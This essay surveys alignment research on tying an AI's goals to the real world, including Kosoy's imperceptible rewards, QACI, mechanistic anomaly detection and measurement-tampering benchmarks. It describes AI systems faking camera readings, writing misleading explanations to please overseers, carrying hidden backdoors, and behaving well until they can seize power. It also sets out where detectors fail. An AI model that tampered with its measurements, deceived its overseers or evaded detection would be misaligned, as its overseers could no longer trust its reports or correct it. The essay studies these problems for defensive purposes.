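Errors also increase the amount of connection needed. A one-bit signal that is wrong one time in ten carries only 0.53 bits of information. Repeating the signal makes up for the loss if the errors are independent, but not if the agent can cause them.

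### Rewards the agent can't see

One possible anchor is the agent's interface, which de Blanc's method held fixed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) uses it to define goals about things an agent doesn't observe. For example, Alice donates money from Dominica to fight malaria in Africa, but may never see the person whose life she saves.

If a designer attaches rewards to the hidden states of the agent's model, the agent might be unable to learn what to do, even if it could undo all its mistakes. In Kosoy's example, two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does, but the best action under one is the opposite of the best action under the other. Kosoy compares this to someone caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything else.

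Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. Two states *s* and *s′* are the same if, for every policy *π* and every history *h* of actions and observations,

$$P(h\mid s,\pi)=P(h\mid s',\pi)$$

The reward for a lottery between two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment the agent could do that always ends and whose average result equals the reward for the state in which it began.

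Such an experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. Kosoy imagines an agent that uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to check its work, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also studies agents that can't always observe their rewards.

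In the vault, this definition would let the guard value a real diamond above a fake that looks the same, if some test, such as trying to scratch glass, would tell them apart. The goal also still applies after a change of ontology, because any model with the same actions and observations makes predictions about the test. But a designer who starts with a goal in one ontology must still extend it to all the others, and Kosoy leaves open how to choose among the possible extensions.

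Sometimes an experiment supplies the missing bit of information. Kosoy describes a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it does an experiment.

The definition misses some distinctions that matter to the owner. Suppose a thief permanently blinds the guard, which has no other sensors. The guard then observes the same things whether or not the diamond is safe, so both situations count as one state and earn the same reward. This leaves the guard no reason to keep protecting the diamond. Kosoy acknowledges a similar problem with an agent's death. A bodyguard robot that stops a bullet observes nothing afterwards, so its reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests adding another anchor, an outside adviser whom the agent can consult before it does anything irreversible.

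### Labelled examples

A designer could instead label many situations as successes or failures. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a version of this called model-utility learning. The AI learns a world model by predicting well. Separately, it learns a classifier from examples that people have labelled, and the classifier takes the state of the model as input instead of the camera frames. An AI that has to build bridges should then reject a new way of fooling its camera, because the predicted state contains no bridge. If the world model changes, the AI retrains the classifier on the same examples, so the labels preserve the goal through an ontological crisis.

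But the classifier could learn that "bridge" means the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridges for this system. This labelling hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. Designers can use negative examples to teach the AI that a video of a bridge is not a bridge, but no example can count against the labelling hypothesis, because it would have to be a situation that people both did and didn't label as a bridge.

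Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get ten wrong. A learner that adopts the intended meaning, plus a 1% chance of error, must also specify which ten labels were wrong, which takes about 81 bits. The labelling hypothesis predicts the wrong labels too, so it doesn't need those extra bits. A learner that prefers the shortest overall explanation will therefore adopt the labelling hypothesis unless it takes at least about 81 bits more to state than the intended meaning and error rate.

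Demski concludes that the designer has to change how the AI gets its feedback.

### Asking about imagined worlds

Demski suggests asking people about situations that never happened. For example, a robot might keep a diamond behind a locked door on a planet without people. The owner would say that this diamond is safe, but the labelling hypothesis implies that it isn't, because nobody on the planet labels anything. The classifier must have access only to the imagined world, because if it also had access to the owner's answer in the training records, the labelling hypothesis would fit again.

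People can only judge situations they understand, so someone must also find a way to explain the AI's learned model to them. If the explanation leaves out a forger, the owner may call a fake diamond safe. The classifier could then learn to predict what the owner would say after reading the explanation, because that prediction fits every answer the owner gives. An agent whose goal is to have the owner call the diamond safe would have a reason to write misleading explanations, which is the hard problem of wireheading again.

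Imagined cases therefore exclude one bad hypothesis that real examples can't, but the AI's internal structure must still determine how the answers generalise.

### Pointing to a file

The research organisation Orthogonal wanted to avoid human concepts and write an AI's goal entirely in mathematics. Its best-known proposal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person receives a file containing a question, works on it for a fixed time and saves the answer in another file. The goal is a formula that searches mathematical models of the universe for the question file, replaces the question with a different one, and works out what answer the person would then have saved. Linking many such questions together would in effect let the person deliberate for a very long time about what the AI should do.

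The formula's link to the world is a string of bits that appears both in the formula and on somebody's disk. The formula doesn't mention diamonds or happiness, and no change in the AI's ontology can alter the string. The theorems about self-modification are suited to tasks like preserving a fixed formula.

A few hundred random bits are enough to make an accidental match elsewhere very unlikely, but they don't rule out deliberate copies. There might be a backup of the file, or a simulation in which somebody else writes the answer. The formula therefore needs a rule for choosing the original, such as preferring the location with the simplest description. Nobody can run the full search to check that this rule works, so the AI would have to estimate the result. Demski's worry about an idealised society also applies, because a person who deliberates for long enough might simulate an AI that manipulates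 the answer.

### The normal reason for a good picture

The Alignment Research Center proposes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which combines a set of trusted cases with a test of the AI's internal workings. In the vault example, researchers collect data from many nights when the diamond appeared on camera and was certainly there. They then look for an explanation in the predictor's weights for why it predicted those pictures. On a new night, they test whether the same explanation applies.

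Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because the same stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light, but here it does so because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The centre argues that the normal explanation fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom.

A real predictor may predict a good picture for many reasons, and the trusted set may include some cases of tampering. The centre suggests choosing a number *ε* larger than the share of trusted cases that could have been tampered with. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted pictures might be the complete set of good reasons, so a new picture passes only if all such sets explain it.

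For example, suppose the diamond appeared safe on 90% of the trusted nights because nobody came, on 9.9% because the bolt stopped a thief, and on 0.1% for an unknown reason. If *ε* is 0.5%, a set of reasons must cover at least 99.5% of the nights to qualify, so it must include both known reasons. A picture that either known reason explains will pass. A picture that depends on the unknown reason will fail, because the known reasons already cover 99.9% of the nights. But if the bolt had stopped a thief on only 0.3% of the nights, good pictures that depended on the bolt would fail too.

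The centre acknowledges that its method may flag a clever new defence just as it flags tampering. It hopes to solve this with two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there, whether nobody tried to steal it or a new defence worked. If a robber fakes both readings, the robber is their common cause instead. "The diamond is safe" would then be the earliest point where the causes of the two readings normally meet. As with Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, the designer supplies two observable quantities and relies on structure to find the hidden one.

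### Novel defences and half-finished tampering

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the centre, doubts that researchers can draw this line. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. The AI really has protected the diamond, but nothing like this happened in the trusted set. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could classify this defence as normal while still flagging a tampered camera.

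Another proposal is to delete part of the AI's plan and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI is defending the diamond honestly, deleting half its actions might let a thief take it, but the cameras would still agree. If the AI is faking the footage, the same deletion might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Contrast-consistent search can't catch an AI that describes a false world consistently, but this test might, because faking several cameras takes several separate steps.

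Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but points out several weaknesses. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, so researchers would need an efficient way to search them. An AI could pay someone to tamper with all the cameras, in which case deleting the payment would undo the whole deception at once. And if a thief is trying to fake the footage while the AI defends the cameras, deleting half the AI's actions would make an honest plan look like tampering.

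### What detectors have caught

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in code. A "protector" and a "robber" each run commands that can add, remove or replace objects. Three measurements then check how shiny and hard the contents are and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to give the right results. All three measurements therefore pass even though the diamond is gone.

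The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and tried to tell from its internals whether the diamond was really there. They had correct labels only for a trusted set of simpler programs without tampering. In one technique, they trained a probe to distinguish trusted cases from cases in which the measurements disagreed, since the latter often contained failed attempts at tampering. They then used the probe on cases in which every measurement looked good.

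Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The probe for failed tampering also worked best on stories about an AI that might fake its profits, but it was far from perfect. On a task about whether computer programs were correct, no technique beat the baselines. That task contained no strong evidence of failed tampering, though Roger and colleagues don't know whether this explains the result. They also didn't test an AI that was trying to evade the detector.

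In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

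Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama model, and no detector worked well on every task. Detection had usually been easier in an earlier version with only two names, probably because a detector could succeed by detecting whether the prompt mentioned Alice. A detector can therefore learn the wrong distinction from a trusted set, just as it can from labelled examples.

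More recent results are much better. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slight changes to a model's weights and measure how its confidence in each answer varies. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the model's confidence in them should tend to rise and fall together. An answer is suspicious if the model's confidence in it doesn't vary in step with its confidence in the trusted examples.

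They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular feature of the input. One model insulted users whose biographies implied they were software engineers. The new method scored 0.98 on the same scale as Johnston's detectors, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On a model whose training had disguised the backdoor in its activations, the new method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

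The method still needs examples in which people trust the model's mechanism as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues found that detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same backdoor. But a model that had always guarded the diamond to please its grader would use that mechanism in every trusted example, so the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Matolcsi has a related worry about an AI that behaves well until it can safely seize power. Its good behaviour and its betrayal may have the same reason, which is that each helps it gain power at the time.

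### Sampling the world, explaining the model

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on finding explanations in the first place. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights, without running it. For wide networks with random weights, the estimates are more accurate than those from running the network on sample inputs. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder.

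In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the centre, says he thinks researchers still need to observe the world to learn things they can't deduce from a network's weights, such as how often people will ask it for homework help. He considers this safe because nature hasn't been shaped to fool anyone. But training may have shaped the network to look good to people, so he doesn't want researchers to assume that it will behave on new inputs as it did on the inputs they sampled.

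Even a complete explanation of the network would not settle what the AI should aim for. Winer calls this question the most neglected part of the centre's plan. He also writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

Paul Christiano, who wrote the original proposal, returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help researchers train an AI on the causes of good measurements rather than on the measurements. He says the centre has done little recent work on this because finding explanations is probably the main obstacle. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.
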